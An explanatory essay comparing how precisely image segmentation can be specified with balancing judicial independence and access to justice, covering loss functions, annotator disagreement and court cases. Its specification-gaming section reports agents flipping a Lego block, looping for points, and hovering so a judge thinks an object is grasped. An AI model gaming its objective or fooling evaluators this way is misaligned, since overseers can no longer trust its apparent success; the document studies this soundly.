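# Specifying simple and value-laden tasks: image labelling compared with balancing judicial independence and access to justice

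## What it means to specify a task for a machine

A specification states, in code, data or words, what a machine is supposed to do. All software needs one, but machine learning changes what it has to contain. The designer defines what counts as doing the task well, rather than programming the behaviour step by step, and a training procedure searches for behaviour that scores well by that definition. If the definition leaves something out, the behaviour may leave it out too.

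Some tasks are easy to specify. If a system must mark which regions of a photograph show road, cars and pedestrians, people can draw the correct regions by hand, and a formula can measure how far the system's regions differ from theirs. It is harder to specify the task of advising a country on how to balance judicial independence against access to justice. Judicial independence is the freedom of judges and courts to decide without pressure from government, parties or other judges. Access to justice is people's practical ability to bring a claim and get a fair decision at a bearable cost and in a reasonable time. A ministry that sets every judge a monthly quota of judgments may shorten the queue of cases but also put pressure on the judges. Nobody has produced a formula that the people concerned would accept for weighing that pressure against the shorter queue. The task is value-laden, which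 means that its right answer depends on judgments about what is good, fair or important.

### How training uses an objective

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) describe a typical machine-learning method as a statistical model that turns inputs into outputs and a learning algorithm that changes the model as data come in. The algorithm is built around an objective function, a formula that scores the model's outputs. Usually a high score means that the model is doing badly, and training makes many small adjustments to the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up) to lower the score. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts and collects rewards, a high score is good and training raises it.

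Rudner and Toner use the example of the CAPTCHA, the puzzle in which a website asks a visitor to pick out the picture tiles that contain, say, a traffic light. Take 1,000 old tiles, each with a reference label (also called ground truth), which is the answer that counts as correct when someone scores an output. If the model gets 300 tiles wrong, its error is 0.30. The algorithm adjusts the parameters, the error drops to 0.29, and the process repeats until further adjustments bring little or no improvement. Real systems mostly use smoother formulas than a count of mistakes, because a tiny change in the parameters often leaves the count unchanged. Nobody defines a traffic light during this process. The labels identify which tiles contain one, and the formula only has to measure how much the model's answers differ from the labels.

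Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write the general form of such a problem as

minimise over θ:  Ẽ(f_θ) + λ·Ω(f_θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters and f_θ for the model with those parameters. Ẽ measures how badly the model does on the training data, and the tilde indicates that those data are only a sample of what the system will encounter. Ω is a penalty that favours simpler or more robust models, and λ sets its weight. With unlimited data and computing power, the penalty would be unnecessary and Ẽ alone would determine what the model does. Ẽ therefore has to capture whatever the designer cares about.

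### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

Rudner and Toner describe a system's task at three levels, using the example of a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is what the designer writes down, such as an expression that rewards the robot for keeping some distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The revealed specification is what the robot can be observed doing in operation.

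The ideal specification includes breakage, but the formula uses distance from other objects instead. Distance is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. A robot could stay well clear of every vase in the room and still put the mug down hard enough to crack it, without lowering its score. To combine the penalties into one number, the designer must also decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as a centimetre of misplacement. Hardly anyone will mind how the designer decides this for a mug.

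Image labelling needs a proxy as well. Rudner and Toner point out that the designer wants a model that classifies any image correctly, but the objective function specifies the model that misclassifies the fewest images in a given training set. They call predicting the next word of a text a powerful though far from perfect proxy for giving a sensible response to any prompt. In their view, good-enough proxies are easy to find for many of the tasks on which machine learning had advanced most by 2021. On this account, image labelling is easy to specify because its proxy is close to the goal.

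Rudner and Toner give several reasons why a good design specification can be hard to find. The environment or the goal may be too complex for simple equations. Even a simple goal is hard to learn if it takes a long time or many decisions to reach. And the system may meet situations that its designer didn't foresee. Most of these problems also arise with people. Rudner and Toner give the example of a firm that wants its staff to understand a topic and requires them to attend a training session once a year. The staff attend but mostly ignore the session.

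### Able systems and badly stated goals

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving what its author intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples when they wrote *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over so that its bottom face was on top. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. It is easy to forget such requirements, even though they are obvious once stated. In another example, the designers of a boat-racing game gave points for hitting green blocks along the course to encourage progress, and the boat learned to circle and hit the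 same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

These cases come from games and laboratories, and Rudner and Toner grant that engineers usually catch the simplest ones well before release. They worry more about errors that show up only slowly or at large scale. For example, social media companies train recommendation systems to keep users engaged, as measured by clicks or time on the site. Disinformation and extremist material appear to engage some users strongly, so the systems learn to recommend them.

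Maier and colleagues distinguish such behaviour, which comes from a flawed objective, from a failure to achieve the objective. A trained model can fall short of its stated objective because no model of the chosen type is good enough, because the training data misrepresent the world, or because the algorithm stops before it finds the best parameters. For example, an image model with a sound objective may learn to associate insects with foliage and so miss an insect on an unusual background. Even without any of these shortfalls, the mug robot could still crack the mug while doing exactly what its formula rewards. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, make the same distinction for AI alignment as a whole, between the normative problem of specifying how systems should act and the technical problem of making them comply.

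A more capable algorithm can make the results of a bad specification worse. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong objective, while a poorer one would have missed it and stayed closer to the intended result. If the arm had been unable to discover the flip, it might have learned to stack. The same ingenuity is welcome when the objective is right. Their example is move 37, which surprised human experts when AlphaGo played it against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The rules of Go settle who has won, so optimising harder for winning produces better play.

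A proxy offers no such assurance. Goodhart's law, from economics, is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimisation can reach a point where improving the proxy sets back the designer's real goal, and that nobody can identify that point in advance. They think this is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, since avoiding it would require the gap between proxy and goal to meet narrow conditions. Their argument rests on what nobody knows about the gap, so it is weaker where people can check the gap directly, as they can by looking at a labelled photograph.

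### Formulas, examples and instructions

Designers have roughly three ways to state what they want. One is to write a formula. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) takes this approach furthest, proposing a safety specification, which describes mathematically what effects on the world are acceptable, and a mathematical model of how the system affects the world. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, given that model. The guarantee is only as good as the specification, which someone has to write first.

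Another way to specify a task is to give examples. Reference labels are examples of right answers, and a human driver's record of steering and braking can serve as a demonstration. People can often judge a behaviour even when nobody can demonstrate it, and Krakovna and colleagues note that judging whether an outcome has been achieved is often easier than spelling it out. Rudner and Toner describe a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip without anyone having to write an equation for one. It learned from hundreds of human judgments. For each judgment, a person watched two videos and chose the one that looked more like a backflip.

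Examples bring their own errors, though. Krakovna and colleagues describe a grasping task in which the agent learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the human judge to be holding the object. Amazon trained a tool to rate job applicants, using the résumés of people it had hired before. Rudner and Toner report that the tool learned to mark down language such as the "women's" in "women's chess club captain". The company wanted strong candidates, but its examples specified candidates like its past hires. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* suggests that researchers working to align AI with human values often make a similar substitution. Most of the 94 papers it examines never define values and instead rely heavily on preferences, which risks reducing complex and culturally situated ideas to binary choices.

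The remaining way to specify a task is to write instructions in ordinary language. Developers of language models now publish model specifications, which state how a model should behave. Some developers call these documents constitutions. An instruction can mention judicial independence without giving a formula for it. But to train a model on the instruction, the developer still needs people or another model to judge which outputs comply, and those judgments usually become numbers in an objective function. Whoever judges the outputs then faces the difficulty of deciding what counts as compliance, which the writer of a formula would otherwise have faced.

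### From traffic lights to courts

In September 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini opened a new DeepMind safety blog with a post that sorted technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). Robustness concerns whether a system keeps working in unexpected conditions, and assurance whether people can monitor and control it. Rudner and Toner based their series of briefings on the same division. Their briefing on specification opens by contrasting the task of choosing traffic-light tiles, where a precise description is "relatively straightforward", with the many tasks whose nuances are hard to put into mathematical language. They present this as a difference of degree, and their hard cases are social media and recruitment, not law.

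Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, defined a judging machine as one that matches or surpasses human decision-making in every domain relevant to judging, and argued that it might improve access to justice but endanger judicial independence. In *Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence*, Winter, Hollman and Manheim (2023) applied the concepts of specification and assurance to such machines. They asked how anyone could align one with values such as fairness and nondiscrimination, leaving aside why it ought to respect them.

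In *Philosophical Dimensions of the Trial*, Ross, Egler and Bastian (2023) introduce the journal issue that carried Winter and colleagues' paper and summarise its diagnosis. Scholars agree fairly well on which values should guide courts, among them procedural fairness, public trust and equal treatment under the law. But they have not specified, in enough detail to build a system, what a machine should do when those values conflict. Winter and colleagues therefore call for clear guidelines on such conflicts, which assumes that better specifications are possible.

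### Five conditions for a precise specification

The stronger claim that nobody can precisely specify the balance between two legal values needs an argument. One such argument starts from five things that a precise specification seems to require.

1. There is an agreed right answer. To score an output one must compare it with something, and if competent people give different answers, the score depends on whom the designer asked.
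2. The terms of the specification settle new cases. A system will meet inputs that nobody labelled or foresaw, and the specification has to apply to them without a fresh decision each time.
3. Errors have a common scale. Training needs to know whether one output is better than another overall, so mistakes of different kinds must convert into a single number.
4. The measure survives being optimised. A quantity that tracks the goal while nobody is pursuing it may stop doing so once a system, or an institution, works to raise it.
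5. Someone is entitled to fix the other four. Somebody has to choose the labels, the terms, the scale and the measure, and the people whom the system affects must have reason to accept that choice.

Image labelling comes close to meeting all five. People looking at the same photograph mostly agree on where the car is, and "car" covers most vehicles the labellers never saw. A formula can count wrongly labelled points, and a model that gets better at matching careful labels on new photographs is, for most purposes, getting better at the task. Whoever commissions the system usually has the authority to decide whether a wing mirror belongs to the car, and few people will feel wronged by the decision.

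Sceptics will say that the balance between judicial independence and access to justice meets none of the conditions for specifying a task. Informed people disagree about the right balance. Words such as "pressure" and "reasonable time" don't settle how to treat new cases. There is no obvious way to decide how much independence would justify a month's delay. Courts trying to meet a target for closed cases can close them badly. A government that set the balance alone would be setting the terms on which judges review the government's own acts.

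If all five conditions are necessary, one failure is enough to establish the conclusion, so an opponent must rebut every claimed failure or show that a specification doesn't need one of the conditions. The fifth condition gives the opponent some help, because authority can partly make up for failures of the others. A legislature could define undue pressure and set how much delay to accept for a given gain in independence, and a machine could apply both rules. The law would then determine which outputs were correct, and the dispute would be about whether the legislature had the right to set these rules and whether it chose them well.

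## Labelling image regions: how a precise specification works

A digital photograph is a grid of coloured dots, or pixels. In semantic segmentation, a system gives every pixel a label from a predefined list, such as road, car, pedestrian and sky. The pixels that share a label form a mask. People draw reference masks by hand, and a formula compares the system's masks with them.

### From pixels to a score

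A segmentation model starts by giving each pixel a probability for every label, for example 0.9 for car and 0.1 for everything else. Cross-entropy, a standard training formula, uses only the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Azad, Hüttemann and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Functions in the Era of Semantic Segmentation*, give a formula that amounts to

L = −Σ log p_n

where p_n is the probability of the correct label at pixel n, and the sum runs over all the pixels. L is a loss, so lower is better. A pixel adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, but 2.30 if it gave only 0.1. Unlike a count of wrong pixels, this loss changes smoothly.

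Cross-entropy works less well when the object is small. In brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis, healthy points typically outnumber diseased ones by more than 500 to one, according to Salehi, Erdogmus and Gholipour (2017), in *Tversky loss function for image segmentation using 3D fully convolutional deep networks*. A model that finds no disease at all gets nearly every point right. Researchers therefore also use measures of overlap. If Y is the predicted mask and T the reference mask, the two most common are intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice coefficient:

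IoU = |Y ∩ T| / |Y ∪ T|

Dice = 2|Y ∩ T| / (|Y| + |T|)

Suppose the reference mask covers 20 pixels, the prediction also covers 20, and they overlap on 15. The prediction has missed five pixels and added five wrong ones. Together the two masks cover 20 + 20 − 15 = 25 pixels, so IoU is 15/25 = 0.60. Dice is (2 × 15)/(20 + 20) = 0.75. If the whole image has 10,000 pixels, the prediction labels 99.9% of them correctly. An empty mask would label 99.8% correctly, but its IoU and Dice would both be 0.

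For a single mask, Dice always equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two measures rank predictions in the same order, and Dice is higher except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. Azad and colleagues explain that to train a model on Dice, researchers replace the yes-or-no mask with the model's probabilities, so that the score changes smoothly, and subtract that score from 1.

### Why the score means something

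Whether such a score is informative depends on how well the task meets the conditions for a precise specification.

When people draw nearly the same mask, one person's drawing can serve as the right answer, and their level of agreement is a sensible target for the designer. If two people's masks typically have a Dice score of 0.95, a model's mask that scores 0.95 against one of them is as close to it as the other person's is.

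Terms with settled meanings let the specification cover new photographs. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) observe in *SAM 3*, a Meta paper about the segmentation system of that name, that people who build large datasets with a fixed list of labels reduce ambiguity by choosing the list carefully and defining each class. Like legal terms, "car" has some open texture, meaning that it leaves some unforeseen cases undecided, but few of those cases appear in photographs.

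Missed pixels and extra pixels count equally as errors, so they can be added together. A model with five of each has made ten errors and has done worse than a model with eight.

Finally, masks are easy to check. A person can lay a mask over a photograph and see within seconds whether it fits, so people will soon notice if a model has found a way to score well without marking the cars. This is the main protection for the measure when training optimises it. Carion and colleagues used such checks on a very large scale. People accepted or rejected proposed masks, and the team trained language models on their verdicts to do the same. The trained checkers were 77.7% accurate at judging the quality of a mask, against 75% for people, and 81.1% accurate at judging whether the masks covered every matching object, against 81.8%. They roughly doubled the speed of the work, which produced 52 million high-quality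 masks. Developers of language models also depend on easy checking when they reward answers that a program can check.

### Where labellers disagree

Even with these advantages, people often draw different masks. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) examines 2,394 magnified images of moles and other skin lesions, each with at least two masks. Fifteen annotators drew the 5,111 masks. For each image, the researchers averaged the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap, over every pair of masks. The mean was above 0.90 on 818 images, about a third of the total. It was 0 on 23 images, which means that no two annotators marked any of the same pixels.

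*IMA++* (2025), by the same three researchers, describes the larger dataset behind the study and gives figures for the middle of the range. Mean agreement was above 0.8 on 1,582 of the 2,394 images and below 0.5 on 236. Lack of training explains only part of the disagreement. Of the dataset's 16 annotators, 12 had medical degrees and nine were board-certified dermatologists, although the records list some reviewers as novices. Annotators who used the same drawing tool tended to agree more, so a stricter procedure would probably remove some of the disagreement.

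Even a precise specification would not remove all disagreement. Abhishek and colleagues found slightly lower agreement on malignant lesions, with a mean of 0.753 against 0.791 for benign ones. They think this is because malignant lesions tend to be more irregular, with less distinct edges. The gap is small compared with the variation between images, but it means the reference answer is a little less reliable for the patients who have most to lose from an error.

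Someone who needs a single reference mask for the formula can combine the annotators' drawings. *IMA++* provides two combined versions, one from a majority vote on each pixel and one from STAPLE, an algorithm that estimates how reliable each annotator is. But 2,130 of the images have only two masks, and a majority vote can't settle the pixels on which two annotators disagree.

Sometimes experts disagree about whether there is anything to outline. Geshvadi, So and colleagues (2025), in *When Experts Disagree*, had two specialists trace the blood vessels in 66 X-ray images of the brain. The researchers then circled regions in 100 small patches and asked a panel, mostly of doctors and segmentation experts, whether each region showed a vessel. About 90% of the answers were yes where both specialists had drawn a vessel, and about a third were yes where neither had. Each region either contains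 a vessel or doesn't, but nobody can open a living patient's brain to check, so the researchers call the specialists' drawings "pseudo ground truth".

Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026), in *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*, varied how much people could see. They chose five underwater scenes with objects such as rocks, mugs and rubbish, each photographed in clear, cloudy and very cloudy water. They asked volunteers to outline the "objects of interest", and 104 completed the study. As the water got cloudier, people missed more objects. In medium cloudiness, some also mistook bright spots on one rock for several separate objects.

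The volunteers disagreed even in clear water. Some included the holes in mug handles and others left them out. Of the 79 people who saw a clear image, 12 outlined the LEGO baseboard under the objects, which counted as an error, although the researchers call it arguably reasonable. Two people outlined only the plastic sea creatures. The researchers had kept their instructions deliberately vague to avoid telling people what to expect in the cloudy images, and they accept that this probably caused some of the disagreement. In the clear scenes, pooling everyone's masks recovered every object with precise outlines, but in cloudy water it didn't help with objects that nearly everybody had missed.

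Humblot-Renaux and colleagues conclude that scoring a model against one person's annotation may give a "misleading and somewhat arbitrary" estimate of its performance. That seems right for the task as they set it. An instruction covering baseboards and mug handles would have removed much of the arbitrariness in clear water, but no instruction would have helped annotators see through muddy water.

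### Phrases with more than one reading

SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, has no fixed list of labels. The user types a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and the system marks every matching object. This allows ambiguity that a fixed list prevents. "Mouse" may mean an animal or a device, people differ about what is "large" or "cozy", and "mirror" may or may not include the frame.

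Carion and colleagues deal with this ambiguity partly in training. If half the annotators read a phrase one way and half the other, the model minimises its loss by outputting both readings at 50% confidence, and the user gets a combination of conflicting masks that no annotator drew. They therefore gave the model two output modules. For each example, training adjusts only the module that came closer to the annotator's answer, so each can specialise in one reading, and a further component learns to choose between them. This reduced overlapping masks by 15%.

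They also changed what counts as correct. In the most carefully labelled part of their benchmark, three people independently annotate each phrase that may apply to an image. The model's answer is compared with all three annotations, and only the best match counts. A model that includes the mirror's frame gets full credit if any of the three annotators included it. The specification therefore doesn't need a single right answer, provided that the three annotations cover the reasonable ones.

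The main measure, cgF1, multiplies two scores:

cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × IL_MCC

IL_MCC measures how well the model predicts whether the object is in the image. It is 1 for a perfect record and about 0 for guessing. For images that contain the object, pmF1 measures how well the masks fit. A predicted mask counts as a hit if its IoU with a reference mask reaches a threshold, and the researchers average the results over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The mask in the worked example above, with an IoU of 0.60, would be a hit at three of the ten.

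SAM 3 scores 54.1 on this part of the benchmark, and the paper gives human performance as 72.8. It would be easy to read 72.8 as the share of questions that people get right, but there is no independent answer key. For each image and phrase, the researchers took the two annotators who agreed best, and treated one as the prediction and the other as the reference. So 72.8 measures how well people agree when each is matched with the most like-minded colleague available. (For difficult phrases that don't apply to the image, the researchers had only one annotation, and estimated human performance from a sample.)

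Scores depend heavily on which annotators are compared. On the items that three people annotated, the best-matching pairs score 76.2 and random pairs score 55.5. Even with an exact formula, two competent people who follow the same instructions score well below 100. The gap between the best-matching and random pairs shows how much of the distance between 72.8 and 100 could come from people reading a phrase differently. SAM 3's 54.1 isn't directly comparable with the 55.5, because it comes from a different set of items and from the best of three comparisons.

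A user can also say which reading they meant. When the researchers simulated a user who drew boxes around missed or wrongly marked objects, three boxes raised the score by 21.6 points. Someone who wanted the mirror without its frame can see immediately if the frame was included, and correcting the mistake affects nobody else.

### What each error costs

So far every wrong pixel has counted the same. Even equal weighting is a judgment about what matters, and for some uses it is a bad one.

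Suppose the 20-pixel mask marks a tumour. One prediction misses a strip of five pixels along the edge and adds five pixels of healthy tissue. Another adds the same five but misses five scattered pixels in the middle of the tumour. Both have an IoU of 0.60 and a Dice of 0.75. A surgeon who relied on the first might leave part of the tumour behind, while one who relied on the second would probably remove the middle anyway. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) illustrates the general problem with five predictions that have very different shapes but identical Dice and IoU. Measures based on the distance between outlines can tell the five apart, but they often miss holes.

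A consortium of experts warns in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) that researchers often choose unsuitable measures. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) offers decision trees that lead from a description of the problem to suitable measures. This guidance is useful, but someone still has to know which errors are worse and by how much.

The Tversky index makes that choice explicit. If TP is the number of correctly marked pixels, FP the number of extra ones and FN the number missed, it is

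TP / (TP + α·FP + β·FN)

Here α is the penalty for each extra pixel and β is the penalty for each missed one. Setting both to 0.5 gives Dice. Under Dice, a mask that misses five of the tumour's 20 pixels and adds none scores 0.86, and a mask that covers the whole tumour plus five healthy pixels scores 0.89. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, the same masks score 0.81 and 0.93.

Salehi and colleagues proposed training on this index because missed disease is, in their words, "much less tolerable" than a false alarm. They trained networks to find multiple sclerosis lesions in scans of 15 people, using different prices:

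| Price of an extra point (α) | Price of a missed point (β) | Share of lesion tissue found | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 49.9% | 53.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 56.9% | 56.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 65.6% | 46.4% |

When missed lesions and false alarms were penalised equally, the network failed to detect the lesions of one patient who had very few. The researchers recommend a weight of 0.7 on missed lesions, which did best on all their combined measures, including Dice itself. Raising the weight that far was an improvement on nearly any view. Raising it to 0.9 finds more of the disease but produces many more false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to patients afterwards. The combined measures don't provide an independent answer, because each has its own weighting of the two errors built in.

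Other researchers have largely followed the recommendation, and *Unified Focal loss* (2021) reports 0.7 and 0.3 as the most common setting. But the right penalties depend on the use. When a system outlines heart muscle, a pixel at the edge may contain a mixture of tissues and spoil the measurement, so *Accuracy, Uncertainty, and Adaptability of Automatic Myocardial ASL Segmentation using Deep CNN* (2018) suggests that missing a pixel may be better than wrongly including one.

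The penalty for a mistake can also depend on which labels are confused. Under plain cross-entropy, if the correct label gets a probability of 0.1, the loss is the same whichever wrong label gets the rest. Azad and colleagues describe an alternative that uses a table of penalties, so that confusing the left kidney with the right can be penalised less than confusing a kidney with something unrelated. Somebody has to fill in the table, which for 80 labels has to cover 6,320 ways to mistake one for another.

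In 2015 Google's new Photos app, which tagged users' pictures automatically, labelled a photograph of two Black people as "gorillas". One of them, the software developer Jacky Alciné, posted the result on Twitter. Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People 'Gorillas'* (2015) reproduces a news article that also mentions dogs tagged as horses and clocks as hubcaps, and remarks that "some mistakes are bigger than others". The app tagged whole pictures rather than drawing masks, but errors can be counted in a similar way. A count of wrong tags gives the insult and the hubcap equal weight. The insult is worse because of a history of racist abuse, which no measurement of the picture would reveal.

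BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reported that Google said it was appalled. Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, told Alciné that this had been high on his list of bugs you never want to see. So in the ideal specification, or at least Zunger's version of it, the error was already far worse than an ordinary mislabel, but whatever the designers had written down did not prevent it.

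### Is image labelling value-laden too?

A critic could conclude that image labelling is a value-laden task like any other, because someone has to decide how serious a missed tumour edge or an insulting tag is. On this view, the task only looks precise because people rarely discuss the values involved.

The critic is right that the formula doesn't remove the values. One could reply that designers can usually settle the disputes by stipulating an answer, and that doing so loses little. How well this reply works depends on the dispute.

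A precise specification works completely for mug handles. Either convention will do as long as everyone follows it, and a project with different needs can adopt the other.

The penalty for a missed tumour pixel is a more serious matter, since patients bear the consequences. Setting it is a value judgment, but a fairly manageable one, because most people involved agree that missing disease is usually worse than a false alarm, and they can study what happens to patients under different settings. A multiple sclerosis clinic and a heart clinic can also set different penalties without affecting each other.

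Stipulating what counts as a brain vessel is easy but doesn't achieve much. A hospital could decide to count a vessel only if two specialists have drawn it. The score would then be precise, but a surgeon could still block a small vessel that the rule left out. The problem here is a lack of knowledge, though, and people who disagree about the vessel may have the same values.

The gorilla case is the hardest for the reply. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* reports that Google responded by blocking "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "monkey" and related tags, and that the block was still there nearly a decade later. This rule was easy for Google to specify, but it came only after the harm had been done, and it stopped users from searching for their pictures of actual gorillas. It also dealt with only one insult, when a system with thousands of labels can produce many others. Still, nobody defended the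 label. The designers had failed to anticipate and prevent an error whose seriousness was obvious to everyone once it happened, whereas informed people who have thought about courts for years still disagree about how much delay to accept for how much independence.

Designers can also refuse to label something. Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 to return nothing for slurs, and tried to make it do the same for phrases such as "a smart person" or "a dull person". Refusing is itself a value judgment, but it spares designers from deciding which people in a photograph are smart or dull.

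A designer can settle most disputes about image labels by stipulating an answer. This is easy when different users can adopt different answers, when people can see and correct a bad result, or when the designer can drop the question. A country has much less freedom in running its courts. It can't give each litigant their preferred balance between judicial independence and access to justice, and it can't avoid having one, because any way of funding and supervising judges will produce some delay and some pressure on them.

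## Judicial independence and access to justice: what each requires and where they conflict

In European law, both values come from one sentence. Article 6(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone who faces a criminal charge or a dispute over their civil rights to a fair public hearing within a reasonable time, before a tribunal that is independent, impartial and set up by law. The sentence doesn't define independence or a reasonable time, and it includes no explicit right to go to court. Judges have worked out most of what it requires case by case.

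### What makes a judge independent

The UN General Assembly adopted its Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary in 1985. Under these principles, the law should secure judges' terms of office, pay, pensions and retirement age. Judges should keep their posts until they retire or their term ends. They should be suspended or removed only for incapacity or for behaviour that makes them unfit to judge, with unfitness assessed against established standards.

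The Supreme Court of Canada gave a shorter list the same year in Valente v The Queen, when it had to decide whether a judge of an Ontario criminal court was independent of the government. *The Valente Case* (Beaudoin, 2015) lists the court's three conditions as security of tenure, financial security and independence in the administrative matters that directly affect a judge's work. Security of tenure means that the government can't remove a judge at its discretion. The judge may serve until retirement, for a fixed term or for a single task, as long as nobody can arbitrarily cut that period short. Financial security means that the law establishes the judge's right to a salary and pension. Administrative independence covers matters such as which judge hears which case, because a government that could choose the judges for its own cases could influence the outcomes without removing anyone. The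 Supreme Court found that the Ontario judge met all three conditions.

All of these describe a judge's position, not the judge's decisions. The Canadian court held that a tribunal without this status is not independent, however well it seems to have acted in a particular case. Scotland's High Court of Justiciary took the same approach in *Hugh Latta Starrs and James Wilson Chalmers v. Procurator Fiscal, Linlithgow* (1999), usually called Starrs v Ruxton. So nobody can test a court's independence by reading its judgments, whereas a person can test an image mask by laying it over the photograph.

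Judges don't fully agree on what independence is for. In a later case Antonio Lamer, Canada's chief justice, described it as a means of ensuring that people can reasonably see judges as impartial. If they could see this without independence, he added, the requirement would be unnecessary. Lord Prosser, one of the three judges in Starrs, was inclined to treat independence as a requirement in its own right. A government that reduced independence a little but offered the public some other assurance of impartiality could in principle meet the requirement as Lamer saw it, but would not fully meet it as Lord Prosser did.

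### What access requires

Sidney Golder, a prisoner in England, wanted to sue a prison officer for libel, and the Home Secretary refused to let him consult a solicitor. In Golder v UK (1975) the European Court of Human Rights held that the refusal breached Article 6. Guarantees of a fair and speedy hearing would mean little if a government could stop people from starting a case, so the court held that Article 6 implies a right of access to the courts. It added that the right isn't absolute and that states may regulate it.

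Johanna Airey wanted a judicial separation from her husband, which in Ireland only the High Court could grant. She couldn't afford a lawyer, and there was no legal aid for such cases. The Irish government pointed out that she was free to represent herself. In Airey v Ireland (1979), the European Court of Human Rights replied that Convention rights have to be "practical and effective", and it thought it very unlikely that she could present her case properly alone. All 255 people who had started separation proceedings in Ireland between 1972 and 1978 had used a lawyer. The court didn't order Ireland to provide legal aid in every civil case, and a simpler procedure might also have given her access.

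Under Golder, a government must let people sue, and under Airey it must sometimes make sure that they can do so in practice. The cost and delay must also be bearable, a requirement that could seemingly be defined with numerical limits.

### Tribunal fees and the absence of a threshold

Employment tribunals hear claims such as unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages, and until July 2013 they charged no fees. The government then introduced fees to move part of the cost from taxpayers to users, encourage early settlements and discourage weak claims. An individual claimant had to pay £390 to take a simple claim to a hearing and £1,200 for a more complex one, such as unfair dismissal. People with low incomes and little capital could get a full or partial reduction. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)*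 (2017), the government's lawyers couldn't explain how these amounts were chosen.

Before introducing the fees, officials modelled claims falling by either 1% or 5% for every £100 of fee. At the higher rate, a £390 fee would deter about a fifth of the claimants who had to pay it. The number of claims fell by 66–70% and stayed down. In its review, the government estimated that a better economy would have reduced single claims by about 8%, and accepted that the fees had caused a sharp and lasting fall. But it maintained that there was no conclusive evidence that they had *prevented* anyone from claiming. It suggested that people who said they couldn't afford the fee might have meant that they would have to cut other spending.

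The trade union UNISON, which brought the case, answered with worked examples. One was a university secretary bringing up a child alone on a net income of £2,041 a month. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a research charity, put the cost of an acceptable standard of living for such a household at £2,273, so she was already £232 short. The government reached a different figure by leaving out all spending on clothes, personal goods, social life and alcohol. On its calculation she had £202 a month to spare, and could pay for a simple claim by going without those things for two months, or for a complex one by doing so for three and a half. The judges noted that some of this spending, such as replacing clothes a child has outgrown, could only be postponed, and that most claimants have only three months in which to claim.

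The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the fees. It asked whether they created a real risk of effectively preventing people from having access to justice, or restricted access more than their purposes justified. A fee must be reasonably affordable, which it isn't if a household on a low or middle income has to give up an acceptable standard of living to pay it. ESCR-Net's *R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)*, a case summary by a human rights network, notes that the judges inferred from the fall in claims that many people had found the fees unaffordable, without requiring conclusive proof.

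Fees can also prevent access for people who could pay them, by making it irrational to claim. Suppose an employer owes a worker £500 in wages, and the worker pays £390 to claim it. If winning brings in the £500 and the fee back, the claim is financially worth making with at least a 44% chance of winning. But a study from before the fees were introduced found that only 49% of successful claimants received their full award, even after taking enforcement action. If we count partial payments as nothing, the worker needs an 89% chance of winning.

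The judges didn't set a maximum fee or say how large a fall in claims would count as a breach. They didn't need to, because the harm was very large and the benefits were small. The government had expected to recover about a third of the tribunals' costs but recovered less than a fifth. The share of successful claims fell, which suggests that the fees weren't filtering out weak ones, and settlements became slightly less common. The case is therefore a poor guide to a fee that cuts claims by 10% and pays for more judges.

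Lower courts dismissed UNISON's first and second challenges to the fees, the first as premature because the evidence was too thin. But the Supreme Court held in 2017 that the fees had been unlawful from the day ministers made them. An adviser to those ministers in 2013 would have had the legal principle and a forecast that turned out to be badly wrong.

### Scotland's temporary sheriffs

UNISON concerned a conflict between access to justice and public money. In Starrs v Ruxton, a policy that helped people get their cases heard conflicted with the independence of the judges who heard them.

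Scotland's sheriffs are judges, and their courts handle most of the country's civil and criminal cases. A 1971 law allowed the Secretary of State for Scotland to appoint temporary sheriffs if a sheriff was ill, if a post was vacant, or if it seemed expedient for any other reason "in order to avoid delay". By the 1990s ministers were using the last of these grounds for every appointment. In 1985 there were 88 permanent sheriffs and 61 temporary ones. By 1999 there were 110 permanent sheriffs and 129 temporary ones, and the temporary ones sat on just under 25% of court days, up from about 18% ten years earlier.

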